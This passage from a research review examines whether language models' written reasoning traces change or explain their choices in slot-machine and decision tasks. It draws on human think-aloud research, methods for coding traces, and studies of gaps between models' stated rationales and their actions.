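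0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.86

On average, the step-by-step prompt improved accuracy by 9.0% and the step-back prompt by 3.1%. The task is a calculation, so this result fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics.

The second measure, "model-basedness", captures how much a player's strategy takes the structure of the task into account. A player picks a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, which reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet otherwise. On arrival, the player trades with an alien who may give treasure. Suppose the player picks planet Y, lands on X by accident, and finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded picks Y again, but one who considers how the ships work picks X, because that ship is more likely to reach the planet with the treasure. The score measures how much the effect of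 a reward on repeating a choice depends on whether the ship reached the chosen planet.

The step-by-step prompt raised this score by 65% and the step-back prompt by 119%. But Coda-Forno and colleagues note that both strategies earn the same reward on average in this version of the task, so the prompts made the models play more deliberately without any expected gain. The treasure collected would therefore not have revealed the change, and a reader who saw only the traces might have concluded that the models normally plan this way.

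The researchers explain the difference between the prompts by proposing that working in steps suits calculation, while abstraction helps a model represent the structure of a problem. They present this as an initial observation, and that caution seems right. The step-back prompt also allowed slightly more writing (two parts of up to 60 words each, rather than 100 words), and an average over five models is weak evidence about any one of them. The percentages are changes in a regression coefficient, so 119% does not mean that the models used the strategy in twice as many rounds.

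### Tasks where deliberation hurts people

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that written reasoning helped models with trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer, though ChatGPT models still solved most of them when told to give the shortest possible answer without explaining. On other tasks, putting thoughts into words can make people do worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same happens to models on six of these tasks from psychology.

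Most of the tasks involve judgement rather than preference, so they have right answers. The table shows results for two of the models tested. Figures are percentages correct, except in the third row, where lower is better.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a letter string follows hidden rules | 87.5 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.7 |
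| Matching a face | 64.0 | 51.2 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| Learning labels with exceptions (passes needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | 53.2 | 93.9 | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Estimating water levels in tilted cups | 38 | 40 | 42 | 38 |
| Choosing the best apartment, close options | 47 | 45 | 50 | 62 |
| Choosing the best apartment, clear winner | 80 | 87 | 81 | 95 |

In the letter-string task, the model sees 15 strings that follow a hidden set of rules and judges whether a new string follows them too. The reasoning prompt, "Please reason about your answer before answering", prescribes no steps, so it is closer to a think-out-loud prompt than most wordings in this literature. The direct prompt asked for only "Yes" or "No", with a 10-token limit to enforce this.

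In one failed trace, GPT-4o writes that all the example strings have seven letters, though several have five or six, and then rejects a valid six-letter string for being too short. That reasoning clearly accounts for the wrong answer, but GPT-4o is very unlikely to reason this way when it answers directly and gets 87.5% right. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of neighbouring letters, a better method for these strings, raised its accuracy with reasoning only to 68.4%.

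The third task is the closest to a bandit, because the model learns from feedback. It sees ten vehicles one at a time, guesses which of two labels each one has, and is told whether it was right. It repeats the list until it labels all ten correctly or has made 15 passes. One feature of the vehicles agrees with the label 80% of the time, and each vehicle has a unique licence plate. GPT-4o usually labelled all ten correctly by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it levelled off at about eight out of ten, which is the score for following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions.

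The prompt included the correct labels from earlier passes. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning biased the model towards a general rule and away from the individual cases, as asking for explanations does in people. With a strongly worded instruction to match licence plates, the model performed as well with reasoning as it did when answering directly, so writing out its reasoning was not itself the problem. When it reasoned without that instruction, the model favoured a strategy that is easy to state in words. A model that thinks out loud in a bandit task could likewise favour average payouts.

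The apartment task is the closest to an everyday decision. The model reads statements about 80 features of four apartments and picks the best. People who had to absorb many such statements in a few minutes chose worse after deliberating than after a distraction. Models could reread every statement, and most did better with reasoning. Llama 3.1 70B's score dropped sharply, but this was because it often failed to name an apartment. However, the "best" apartment was the one with the highest average rating, and GPT-4o supplied the ratings on behalf of an average tenant. A reasoning trace that adds up advantages therefore follows almost the same procedure as the scoring. A tenant who cares about only three of the features might prefer a different apartment, but that choice would be scored as wrong.

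Liu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to whether a model shares the limitation that causes trouble for people. Faces and irregular patterns are hard for both people and models to describe in words, while a small working memory is a human problem. This explanation is a sensible guide to where to look for harm, but the results don't show how often harm occurs, because the researchers chose tasks where they expected it. Their 50 comparisons showed a larger average drop in performance than any of 100,000 random samples from a set of 378 comparisons by Sprague and colleagues. The explanation also doesn't account for differences between models, such as why reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score on letter strings by 23 points but did not lower Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

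Some follow-up work studies attitudes rather than accuracy. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is based on the idea that implicit-bias tests may draw on the same kind of pattern learning as the letter strings. It reports that reasoning reduces measured bias in some cases but not all. A bias score obtained with reasoning may therefore not apply to the same model when it answers directly.

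### Risk and delay

There is much less evidence on choices between gambles, or between money now and money later. *CogBench* includes both kinds of task, but Coda-Forno and colleagues did not try their reasoning prompts on either. In its risk task, each pump of a balloon earns a point, but a burst loses all the points from that balloon. When answering directly, the well-known models they examined tended either to never take a risk or to always pump.

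More recent studies include reasoning models but don't isolate the effect of a reasoning trace. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that two models were both more risk-averse than people, though the reasoning model, o1-mini, came closer to human choices. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap could have many causes. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether models, like people, take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. They often did, but the wording of the scenario explained much of the variation in their risk-taking. Any comparison of prompts would have to keep the scenario's wording fixed.

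*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, and told them to answer with the option text only. A consistent chooser becomes more willing to wait as the extra money grows, and less willing as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several thinking variants, did not show this pattern. If a model's choices follow no consistent pattern to begin with, it makes little sense to say that a trace has changed its preference, though the trace might have created one.

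There seems to be no direct test that gives one non-reasoning model the same choices with and without an invitation to think out loud. One item in *CogBench* offers 500 dollars now or 550 dollars in 12 months. A model that writes first would probably work out that waiting earns 10%, compare this with the interest on a savings account, and choose to wait. Given two gambles, it would probably calculate the expected payouts and choose the gamble with the higher one. If so, thinking out loud would make models look more patient and less averse to risk, because a rate of return is easier to put into words than a dislike of waiting. Varying the amounts and delays across many such items would show whether the invitation shifts a consistent preference or only makes the answers more orderly.

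## What human think-aloud studies show about verbal reports

Psychologists ran think-aloud studies on people long before anyone tried the method on a language model. In these studies, a person says whatever comes to mind while doing a task, and researchers use the transcript to work out how the person did it. Early studies covered chess, physics problems and puzzles, often with only a few participants because coding the transcripts by hand was slow.

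As with models, researchers debate whether a person's verbal report shows why they chose as they did and whether asking for the report changes the choice.

### Reporting a thought and explaining a choice

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, based their theory of these reports on short-term memory, which holds the few things a person is attending to at the moment. Someone who thinks aloud puts those contents into speech as they come and go. What this involves depends on the thought and on the instructions:

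- The thought may already be in words, as when someone adding in their head mutters "seven, carry the one". Saying it aloud takes almost no extra work.
- The thought may be an image, such as a shape turning round. The person has to describe it, which takes effort but brings in no new information.
- The instructions may ask for something the person would not otherwise attend to. Reasons for acting often fall into this group, and so do details of behaviour such as where the person is looking. The person then has to monitor themselves or make inferences on top of doing the task.

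The theory predicts that talking changes how people do a task only when the instructions make them attend to something new. In a proper think-aloud study, researchers therefore ask people to say what they are thinking, without asking them to explain it.

Verbal reports also depend on timing. People give concurrent reports while they are thinking and retrospective reports afterwards. Just after a single choice, a person may still remember what they were thinking. After a long series of choices, a person asked "How did you do these tasks?" may piece together a general answer from a few memories. Practice also leaves people with less to report, because repeated thinking often becomes automatic. Someone in round 250 of the drifting four-machine game might switch machines without any thought they could put into words.

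Ericsson and Simon treat a verbal report as behaviour that a theory has to explain, like a response time, rather than taking it at face value. Suppose an experimenter asks whether a person broke a problem into subgoals. A "yes" proves little, since the person could say it without remembering anything. But if the person immediately names specific subgoals that suit the problem and match other evidence of how they solved it, the answer is hard to explain unless those subgoals were in memory.

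The same standard is useful for a model's trace. A researcher can check a specific statement such as "I have tried machine 2 only once", whereas "I want to balance exploring and exploiting" fits any choice the model might make next.

### Causes that people leave out

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report what led to their choices. In their best-known experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop as part of a supposed consumer survey. They asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and then why. People picked the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

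Nisbett and Wilson aren't sure why position mattered. They suggest that shoppers may habitually look along the whole row before choosing, which favours whatever they see last. They also propose that when people give reasons for a choice, they draw on general beliefs about what causes such choices, not on a memory of how they made this one. Few people believe that a stocking's quality depends on its place on the table, so they don't think of position as a reason. On this account, reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

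They admit that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. This is less likely in another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named examples from various categories. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs raised the share of intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide is the best-known detergent. When the researchers asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced them. But these reports were a poor guide to which cues had worked. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the cue could have affected.

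Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. (They add that their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants' reports.)

Ericsson and Simon reply that people in such experiments never attended to the information they are asked for, so they have to infer an answer instead of remembering one. The questions also came after the choice, but thinking aloud during the comparison would probably not have revealed the effect of position either. A shopper might have said that the last pair felt a little smoother, and this could have been an accurate report of a thought caused by the pair's position.

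*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection with a related distinction, arguing that critics confuse the psychological causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. If so, the stockings experiment doesn't show that people were wrong about their own thinking. But why a player picked machine 2 is a question about causes, so this defense is little help in answering it. A trace could contain only true statements and still leave out a cause, such as the order in which the prompt lists the machines.

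### Whether thinking aloud changes what people do

Psychologists call a change in behaviour caused by having to verbalise one's thinking "reactivity". A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best covered 94 studies and, according to *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour.

Wurgaft and colleagues then ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. They assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, and 60 people to play without that instruction. For each problem, players had three minutes to make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given 1, 5, 6 and 8, for example, (8 − 5 + 1) × 6 works.

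People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and the control group solved 53%. The gap is borderline significant, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud also slowed people down, from an average of 118 seconds to 125. This may explain the lower success rate, since slower players were more likely to reach the time limit.

If talking had changed people's methods, it would probably have changed which problems they found hard. The researchers tested this by comparing success rates on each problem. These rates correlated at 0.83 between two halves of the think-aloud group and at 0.79 between the think-aloud and control groups, and the difference was not significant. Talking seems to have made people slower without changing how they searched for an answer.

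The researchers discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant, even though a voice detector prompted quiet participants to say more. A model that responds to "You can think out loud" with only a number behaves much like the participants in those trials.

Thinking aloud probably slows choices too, since speech takes time in any task. The unchanged pattern of difficulty is less informative about choice, because the Game of 24 has right answers that don't depend on preferences. In a choice between gambles, people have to decide how much each feature matters, and talking could lead them to give more weight to the features that are easiest to put into words. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment could not have detected such a shift.

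In an older experiment, *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students work on four tasks, including a choice task, some silently and some while thinking aloud. The table compares thinking aloud with working silently.

| Task | Change in accuracy | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | +20 points | +22% |
| Adding three-digit numbers mentally | −14 points | +7% |
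| Anagrams | Not significant | +44% |
| Completing visual patterns | Not significant | +7% |

In the gambling task, students had to multiply to find which of two gambles had the higher expected payoff. One pair offered a 32% chance of $6.90 or a 54% chance of $4.30, so the second was better, at $2.32 against $2.21. Russo and colleagues suggest that students who thought aloud took fewer shortcuts in these tedious calculations because they knew others would hear them. In the mental addition task, partial results already fill short-term memory, and talking may have competed for the same capacity. The researchers acknowledge that both explanations are speculative. Each accuracy comparison is also between two groups of only six students.

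Under Ericsson and Simon's theory, thinking aloud should not have affected the gamble task, because the numbers were easy to put into words and the instructions asked only for thoughts. Russo and colleagues conclude that theory can't yet guarantee that thinking aloud is harmless, so each experiment needs a silent group.

The later meta-analysis deserves more weight than an experiment on 24 students. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) also found no disruption, in two studies with 201 people who answered non-mathematical trick questions. But an average over many tasks can hide opposing effects. Across Russo and colleagues' four tasks, overall accuracy did not change significantly, despite a large gain in one task and a large loss in another.

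### What transcripts add to a record of choices

A transcript can suggest what a person never considered. In the Game of 24, people solved only 20% of the 29 problems that required division, compared with 59% of the rest. According to the transcripts, 47% of the people who got a division problem wrong never tried division, so many of them probably failed because it didn't occur to them.

In studies of risk, transcripts also predict what people choose. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, asked 72 students to choose between gambles and to say their thoughts aloud before pressing a button. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices when given both the gambles and the transcripts, but only 51.1%, about the same as guessing, when given the gambles alone. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* (2025), a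 later analysis by the same three researchers of 44,038 pairs of transcripts and choices, reports that language models given the transcripts predicted choices better than classic choice models and neural networks did.

Prediction of this kind is weaker evidence than it appears. A person who says "I'll take the sure thing" before pressing the button has already announced the choice, so GPT-4 can predict it without using the person's reasons. The 2024 paper does not mention removing such remarks. High accuracy therefore shows that people mostly do what they say they will do, but it doesn't show that the reasons they gave produced the choice.

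The same problem affects *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), which used a language model to identify reasons in people's written comments on their choices between lotteries. The reasons agreed with the choices in 95% of trials, but this doesn't show that the reasons caused the choices. A shopper who chose the right-most stockings and praised the weave would also have given a reason that agreed with the choice. A more informative result is that the reasons varied more with the structure of the lotteries than with the person, which is a problem for choice models that assume each person weighs risks in one fixed way.

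Transcripts may also help researchers choose between equations that fit the same choices about equally well. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 people who had each talked through 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote candidate choice models as short programs and repeatedly tried to improve on the best one so far. It worked from the person's choices alone in one condition and also had the transcripts in the other. The researchers scored the candidates on ten choices the language model had not seen.

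Adding the transcripts improved the score for 59.7% of the people, and the average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.001). It also changed which type of choice model came out best for 69.4% of them. In many of these cases, a model that first transforms and combines the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble replaced one that calculates a value for each gamble and takes the difference.

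The improvement in fit is the more convincing of these results, although fit didn't improve for about 40% of people. The change in type is harder to interpret because the researchers don't report how often two searches using only the choices end with different types of model. This might happen for many people, since the search has a random element and each search used at most nine choices. Some of the 69.4% could therefore be ordinary variation between searches.

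*Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* deals with choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as $50 today or $70 in three months. One strategy is to judge each option as a whole and take the better one. Another is to compare the amounts and the delays separately, then decide whether an extra $20 is worth a three-month wait. Three language models rated the think-aloud transcript of each choice for signs of these strategies. In the first experiment, where people chose freely, the ratings captured individual differences that also appeared when the researchers fitted choice models.

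In the second experiment, the researchers told people how to choose, and the ratings detected the resulting change in strategy. This is firmer evidence because the researchers caused the change and knew what the transcripts should contain. But people may have talked in the terms of the instructions without fully following them, so their choices still need a separate check.

In all these decision studies, participants could read the odds or the delays on the screen. But a bandit player has to learn the payouts from experience, and some of that learning may never become a thought the player can report.

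### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

When people think aloud, their speech is meant to accompany thinking that would happen anyway. Ericsson and Simon describe the speech as "passively dependent on" the thinking. A model's trace, by contrast, is part of the input to its choice, so it can change that choice directly.

The human and model studies also use different control conditions. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, students typically spent about 34 seconds on a gamble when silent and 41 seconds when talking, so both groups had time to multiply. A model told to answer directly has no comparable time to think, so the prompt is closer to demanding an instant answer than to asking someone to think quietly. The weak reactivity found in people is therefore no reason to expect a model's choices to stay the same when it thinks out loud, and it doesn't conflict with the large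 changes in Gemini's and DeepSeek's exploration.

The difference is one of degree, because people can also use what they hear themselves say. Russo and colleagues cite evidence that speaking partial results aloud improves simple arithmetic. Written notes might be a closer human parallel to a trace, as when a player writes down each machine's average and reads the list before choosing.

Ericsson and Simon trust concurrent speech because, in their theory, it draws on the same short-term memory that the person is using for the task. That argument doesn't cover a language model, which can write a plausible sentence about the payouts that has no bearing on its choice. However, an experimenter can rewrite a model's trace and see whether the choice changes, which nobody can do with a person's thoughts.

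Model traces also read differently from human ones. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with ten students who had thought aloud while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. The students' 630 remarks were often brief and fragmentary. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to act as a novice and produce the next one. After a student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through the whole problem.

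GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. Adding context, including the problem and the tutor's feedback, made them even longer and more coherent. The model also overestimated how well the students would do. On average, it gave them a 69% chance of getting the next step right, or 83% with the extra context, but they succeeded about 36% of the time. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2-7B, showed the same tendencies.

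Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn from experts' polished solutions, which leave out a beginner's hesitation and frustration. Models also lack the limits on working memory that break up human speech. The study covers only ten students and one subject, and imitating a student differs from thinking out loud about one's own choice. But the slot-machine prompt also gave the models the role of "a real human agent". A tidy trace from that game may partly reflect how models usually write, so its lack of hesitation is weak evidence that the choice was clear-cut.

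## Comparing what the traces say with what the models choose

Ericsson and Simon treated a verbal report as behaviour to check against other evidence. Such checking is easier with a language model in a bandit task than with a person, because the prompt contains all the information the model has about the machines. A researcher can compare each sentence of a trace with the list of payouts, then check whether the model's choice fits the trace.

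### How researchers code a trace

Coding a trace means splitting it into statements and giving each one a label from a fixed list. For a bandit task, five labels cover most of what matters: recalling payouts, calculating or comparing averages, mentioning uncertainty, mentioning the rounds left, and stating a rule for choosing. Counting these labels across many traces shows what a model tends to mention or omit.

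*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) describes a full procedure for labelling traces from models that write and repair code. The researchers split each trace at blank lines, and split long segments again at words such as "Now" and "Wait". They developed the labels over four rounds of reading, using 48 traces. They then checked whether annotators agreed on 8 traces, and went on to label 104. Each segment got one label, for its main behaviour.

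Giving each segment only one label is too coarse for a slot-machine trace of four or five sentences. One sentence in the Gemini trace contains an observation that the model has played machine 1 less often, the model's choice, and a reason for that choice. Coders of such short traces should label clauses or allow several labels per sentence.

Agreement between coders is also easy to overrate when a label is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 10% of statements as mentioning uncertainty. If they did this at random, they would still agree on 82% of statements, mostly because both left the label off. An observed agreement of 90% closes only 44% of the gap between 82% and 100%. (Statisticians call this fraction Cohen's kappa.)

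Language models can do the coding when there are too many traces to read. Wurgaft and colleagues had both people and a language model turn Game of 24 transcripts into graphs, then counted the edits needed to turn one coder's graph into another's. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a study of coordination games, used a language model as a judge and measured how similar traces were in meaning. Similarity in meaning is a poor measure for bandit traces, because "the average is 7" and "the average is 8" mean almost the same thing but can support opposite choices. It can also miss a change in behaviour. In a condition called "picking with thinking", models agreed with copies of themselves 45% of the time instead of 57%, but the analysis of their text showed little difference.

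After the labelling, a program can check the arithmetic. Deciding whether the choice follows from the stated rule takes more judgement, and a coder shouldn't count a rule as a match if it is vague enough to justify choosing either machine.

### Three traces from the slot-machine game

The online appendix by Zhang et al. contains three traces from the two-machine game, one from each non-reasoning model. The last row of the table gives the probability of the model's choice, calculated with the softmax equation using the values fitted to that model's thinking-out-loud games and leaving out perseveration.

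| | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts from machine 1 | 21, 24 | 5, 12 | −8, −6 |
| Payouts from machine 2 | 6 | 10 | −8, 0, −9 |
| Averages | Compares them without calculating | 8.5 and 10 | −7 and −5.67 |
| Uncertainty | No mention | No mention | Small sample, variability, fewer tries |
| Rounds left | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Rule | Take the higher average | Take the higher average | Try the machine with fewer tries |
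| Choice | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 1 |
| Fitted probability of that choice | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

All three traces pass both checks: the arithmetic is right, and each choice follows from the rule the model states.

ChatGPT again chooses the machine that has paid far more. With the values fitted to its direct answers, the equation still gives this choice a probability of 0.97, so the model would almost certainly have made it without thinking out loud. The trace ends with "Arm 1", although the prompt refers only to machines. "Arm" is the technical term, so unless the researchers tidied the example, the model may have recognised the game as a textbook problem, which a record of choices could not have shown.

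DeepSeek picks the machine with the higher average, but that average rests on a single payout. In the trace, DeepSeek notes that it has chosen machine 2 only once, but doesn't treat this as a reason for doubt or for exploring. This is odd because DeepSeek's fitted uncertainty bonus, the largest of the three, shows that its choices over many games lean towards the less familiar machine. If the bonus were zero, the probability of choosing machine 2 would drop from 0.73 to 0.58. This trace doesn't mention that preference, though other DeepSeek traces might.

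Gemini's choice is the most interesting because it goes against the averages. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The Kalman filter puts machine 1 at −6.67 with a standard deviation of 2.18, and machine 2 at −5.48 with a standard deviation of 1.80. Machine 1 is 1.18 points behind.
2. Machine 1's extra uncertainty is worth 1.67 × 0.386 = 0.64 points to Gemini, which leaves machine 1 behind by 0.54.
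3. Multiplying by Gemini's β of 0.297 gives 0.16, and 1 / (1 + e^0.16) = 0.46.

Perseveration would move this to 0.60 if Gemini had just played machine 1, or to 0.32 if it had just played machine 2. The trace doesn't show which machine it played last.

So the equation treats as close to a coin flip a choice for which Gemini gives a clear reason. The two don't contradict each other. The equation averages over all the traces that Gemini might write from this history, and once Gemini has written that it will try machine 1 again, there is little chance left in the matter. If a researcher replayed the same five payouts 100 times, the equation predicts that Gemini would pick machine 1 about 46 times. It would probably cite the small sample in most of those replies, and machine 2's better average in most of the others. Every trace could fit its choice, and none would explain why the small sample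 won on that occasion. (With the values fitted to Gemini's direct answers, the figure is 0.42, so Gemini would apparently pick machine 1 almost as often without writing a reason at all.)

Gemini also writes that machine 2's payouts have varied more, which counts against its choice. More varied payouts make an average less certain, and that is a reason to explore machine 2. The version of UCB that Zhang and colleagues used takes this spread into account and would put machine 2 more than five points ahead. In this game both machines have the same spread around their averages, so the number of tries is the better guide, but the prompt doesn't include this information. A coder who only ticked "mentions uncertainty" would miss that the two remarks conflict.

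Zhang and colleagues print three chosen examples to confirm that the prompt's wording produces reasoning. These examples show what the prompt can elicit, but not how often. Each model made 3,000 choices in this game while thinking out loud, and another 4,500 in the four-machine game, from which they print no example. A random sample of about 400 replies per model would be enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, what share mention uncertainty.

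### How many options a model tries

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) compared written reasoning with choices on a much larger scale. They used the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open non-reasoning models. In their main game, the model presses coloured buttons for 50 rounds. They prompted it either to give only its choice or to "Think step-by-step" and write a short thinking process.

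With ten buttons and no written reasoning, all three models tried about 25% of the buttons on average over 64 games. With reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%. The models tried almost no new buttons after the first ten rounds. When the researchers doubled the game to 100 rounds for the smallest and largest models, neither started exploring again. With 20 buttons, even the larger models tried only 45%.

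Some arithmetic shows what this costs. The true averages of the buttons come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of two or three random buttons has an average of about 0.7, the best of four about 1.0, the best of six or seven about 1.3, and the best of ten about 1.5. If a model finds the best of the buttons it tries, written reasoning therefore recovers most of the loss for the larger models. (This is only a rough guide, because a greedy player stops trying new buttons sooner when an early one pays well.)

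Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also stopped exploring early, and reasoning generally helped them too. Exploration also depended on the labels, and the largest Gemma model tried almost 90% of the ten options when they were labelled with numbers instead of colours.

Schmied and colleagues also looked for frequency bias, a tendency to pick whatever appears most often in the history, even if it pays badly. They took short histories of random play, repeated the last choice up to 100 more times, and measured the probability the model gave to each button. The smallest model picked the most frequent button in 96% of cases, and gave it a higher probability as the repetitions increased. The largest did so in only 14% of cases and was mostly greedy instead. The researchers counted a choice as frequent only when another button had a better record, so these figures exclude sensible repetition.

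This test measured the choice probabilities directly, apparently without any written reasoning, so it doesn't show what a trace would contain. But a model is unlikely to write "I choose blue because blue appears most often", because frequency, like the position of the stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's shop, influences the choice without sounding like a reason for it.

### The gap between knowing and doing

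The study's best-known result is a mismatch between the model's reasoning and its choices. Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to follow UCB by writing down the algorithm, calculating the value of every button, and choosing according to those values. The model played 64 games of 50 rounds each, with up to 2,048 tokens per choice.

A rationale counted as correct if the button with the highest value in the model's calculations also had the highest true UCB value, even if the calculated numbers weren't exact. The researchers then sorted the choices into three groups. An optimal choice takes the button with the highest UCB value. A greedy choice takes the button with the highest value among those already tried, when that isn't also the optimal choice. Anything else is "other". The table gives each combination of rationale and choice type as a share of all choices.

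| | Optimal choice | Greedy choice | Other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect rationale | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

Of the correct rationales, 64% led to a greedy choice and only 24% to the optimal one. The paper gives the share of correct rationales as 87% in its text and 89% in its appendix, and the top row adds up to 90.3%, but these differences hardly matter.

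However, the definitions make "knowing" easier than it sounds. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value. Once the model has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so a choice can be greedy but not optimal only while some button remains untried. In those rounds, a model can get the top value right by writing "infinite" next to an untried button, without doing any arithmetic. The 87% is therefore weak evidence that the model can calculate UCB values. The failures also aren't independent, since a model that ignores an untried button for 40 rounds adds 40 greedy choices to the table.

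The paper's sample trace shows what such a failure looks like. The model has pressed blue four times and green seven times, and has tried nothing else. It writes the formula correctly, and then makes several errors:

| | Value in the trace | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, average | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Blue, UCB value | 1.17 | 1.58 |
| Green, average | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Green, UCB value | 1.47 | 1.62 |
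| Untried buttons, UCB value | Infinite | Infinite |

The model writes "We'll explore these later" next to the infinite values, then says that green has the highest value and chooses it. The arithmetic errors made no difference here, because no finite value could exceed the infinite value of an untried button.

Schmied and colleagues present this as a model that knows the algorithm but acts wrongly. That fairly describes the calculations, but the choice follows from the sentence just before it, which is false, so the contradiction is between two parts of the reasoning rather than between the reasoning and the choice. After choosing, the model adds that UCB favours green because more observations make its average more reliable, which is backwards, since more observations shrink the bonus. A coder who read the whole reply would hesitate to say that this model knows how UCB works.

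The researchers tried stronger prompts in preliminary tests, including hints that infinite values always win. They report similar findings but give no figures. Unclear instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the findings.

The size of the gap varies greatly with the model and the test. *PaperGuide* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on a three-option version of the task. Only 13.7% of the model's rationales were correct, and it acted on 41.6% of those. Guessing would pick the right option a third of the time, so many of the incorrect rationales probably lacked usable calculations. A version of the model trained to read scientific papers gave correct rationales 16.5% of the time and acted on 50.3% of them.

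### Training a model on its own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues also tried to fix these failures with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and a choice, and training makes the whole reply more likely if the rewards that follow in the game are higher than expected. A reply without a valid choice gets a penalty. They trained the two smaller Gemma models for 30,000 updates and tested them on new games.

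Training lowered the smallest model's regret and raised the share of the ten buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. When the history contained up to ten repetitions, the share of choices going to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but the bias toward that button remained strong after many more repetitions. The paper's results for the nine-billion-parameter model conflict. The main text reports lower regret after training, while the appendix reports that the untrained model did better in the same comparison. The researchers suggest that the extra exploration may not have improved results within 50 rounds.

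They also conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they did not measure this directly. They measured the gap only in the largest model, because the smaller ones struggled with the calculations, but trained only the smaller ones. Better play after training could come from a narrower gap, better reasoning, or simply a habit of trying more buttons.

Written reasoning mattered during this training. A model trained without it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. But the researchers also trained a model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, and it reached about the same regret as UCB whether or not the examples included written calculations. A model can therefore learn to explore well without producing a trace if it has good examples to copy.

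Making the models try every button at the start lowered regret the most. This suggests that they could choose reasonably among known options and that their main weakness was leaving options untried.

The rewards in this training depend on the choice, not on the accuracy of the reasoning. Suppose a model learns to write "let's explore" whenever the history is short, and the phrase makes it more likely to choose an untried button. Training would reinforce the phrase even if the calculations around it were wrong. Better choices are therefore not evidence that the traces have become better explanations.

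### Mismatches in newer models

Gaps between words and actions also appear in 2026 models, in tasks where it is less clear which action follows from a belief. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and write a rationale for each order, then compared the rationales with the simulation's hidden state. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named 84–88% of the hidden problems, such as port congestion, usually within a week. Yet two of the four had higher costs than a simple rule that ignores the warning signs.

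In the scenarios with long-lasting problems, 34–43% of the correctly diagnosed weeks still ended with empty shelves. A model could act on a correct diagnosis and still run out, because sea freight takes three weeks to arrive and the problems that are easiest to notice are also the hardest to fix. The two models with the highest costs ran out least often in diagnosed weeks, so a count of empty shelves would rank them as the best at acting on what they wrote, but their traces suggest that they spent too much on protection.

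*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that in 3.1–9.1% of cancer-treatment questions, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not reflect it. A model can mention a treatment in order to reject it, so some of these cases may be errors of judgement rather than failures to act on knowledge.

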